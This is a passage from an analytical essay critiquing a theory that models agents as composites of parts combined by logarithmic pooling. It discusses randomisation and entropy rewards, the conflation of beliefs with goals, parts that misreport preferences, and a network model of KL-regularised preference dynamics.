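It is also strange that a part can do better than it would in sole control. This is possible only because an agent in this theory draws outcomes at random instead of choosing its favourite. When Work alone controls the evening, the person stays in a tenth of the time, although Work would always get more welfare from going out. Moving one percentage point of probability from resting to going out would raise Work's welfare by 0.034, about six times what it gains by joining Rest. Joining Rest helps Work by making its choices less random, which Work could do without Rest.

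Agents may have a reason to randomise. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) uses a standard result that provides one. An agent that maximises expected utility minus a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution should give each outcome a probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its utility. If the reference distribution is uniform, the penalty is equivalent to a reward for entropy, and the agent's best choice is the kind of distribution that Lee and colleagues assume. But if we count this reward as part of the agent's welfare, the welfare gap becomes −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is never positive. No part can then gain from joining, and Work and Rest would each lose about 0.008 in the example where both gained 0.006. The theorems about joint gains therefore require agents to randomise without benefiting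 from it.

### Expecting and wanting

Using one distribution for both beliefs and goals creates a further problem. Someone who is 90% sure of losing their job doesn't usually want to lose it, but an agent with that distribution gets more welfare from losing the job than from keeping it.

Lee and colleagues' first theorem treats what a part wants separately from what it expects, so joint gains are possible even with two outcomes. Suppose one part, Work, wants the person to work but is 90% sure they will rest, while another, Rest, wants the person to rest but is 90% sure they will work. Their pooled distribution gives each outcome a probability of one half. Each part expects to get its way half the time instead of a tenth, so both count as better off. But if the distributions are only forecasts, the parts have merely become more optimistic. The gain is real only if the pooled distribution also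 determines what the person does.

The same ambiguity affects the case for the logarithmic pool. If two parts have seen different evidence of rain, the composite should add up their evidence. But if both want to go out, the composite has no reason to want that more than either part does. A rule that treats forecasts and wishes alike can't add up the evidence without also strengthening the wish.

### Parts that respond to each other

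The theory takes the parts' distributions as given, so it doesn't account for parts that misreport them strategically. Suppose an agent can only work or rest. One part, Work, wants to work with probability 0.8, and another, Rest, wants to rest with probability 0.8. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives working a probability of 0.5. If Work reports 0.985 instead of 0.8, this rises to about 0.8. The logarithmic pool is therefore no more incentive-compatible than Harsanyi's sum, and is better suited to components that can't misrepresent themselves than to parts with interests to defend.

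In Vojnović's model, the agents respond to each other, though not strategically. Each agent in a network repeatedly shifts its distribution towards what it prefers while staying close to a reference, which is either fixed or a logarithmic pool of the distributions of the agents it observes. In one example, the central agent values three options at 6, 0 and 0.3, and two other agents value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The central agent has a quarter of the influence because the others give its distribution less weight than it gives theirs.

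- If the references are pools and each agent judges the options by a fixed outside standard, all three agents settle on the first option. Its weighted total is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, compared with 0.75 for the second.
- If the references are pools and the agents judge each option by how often it beats the ones the others currently favour, they settle on the second option. The central agent's strong preference now counts for little more than a mild one, because no option can win a comparison more than 100% of the time.
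- If the references are fixed, the agents never agree.

The same preferences can therefore lead to different collective choices depending on how the parts interact. When the references are pools, an agent's weight depends on how much attention the others give it and how strongly it sticks to its reference. Nobody has to set the weights directly, but one agent can still end up with much of a manager's power. If the agents judge options by a fixed standard, an agent that never changes its distribution can determine the distributions all the others end up with, provided its influence reaches them.
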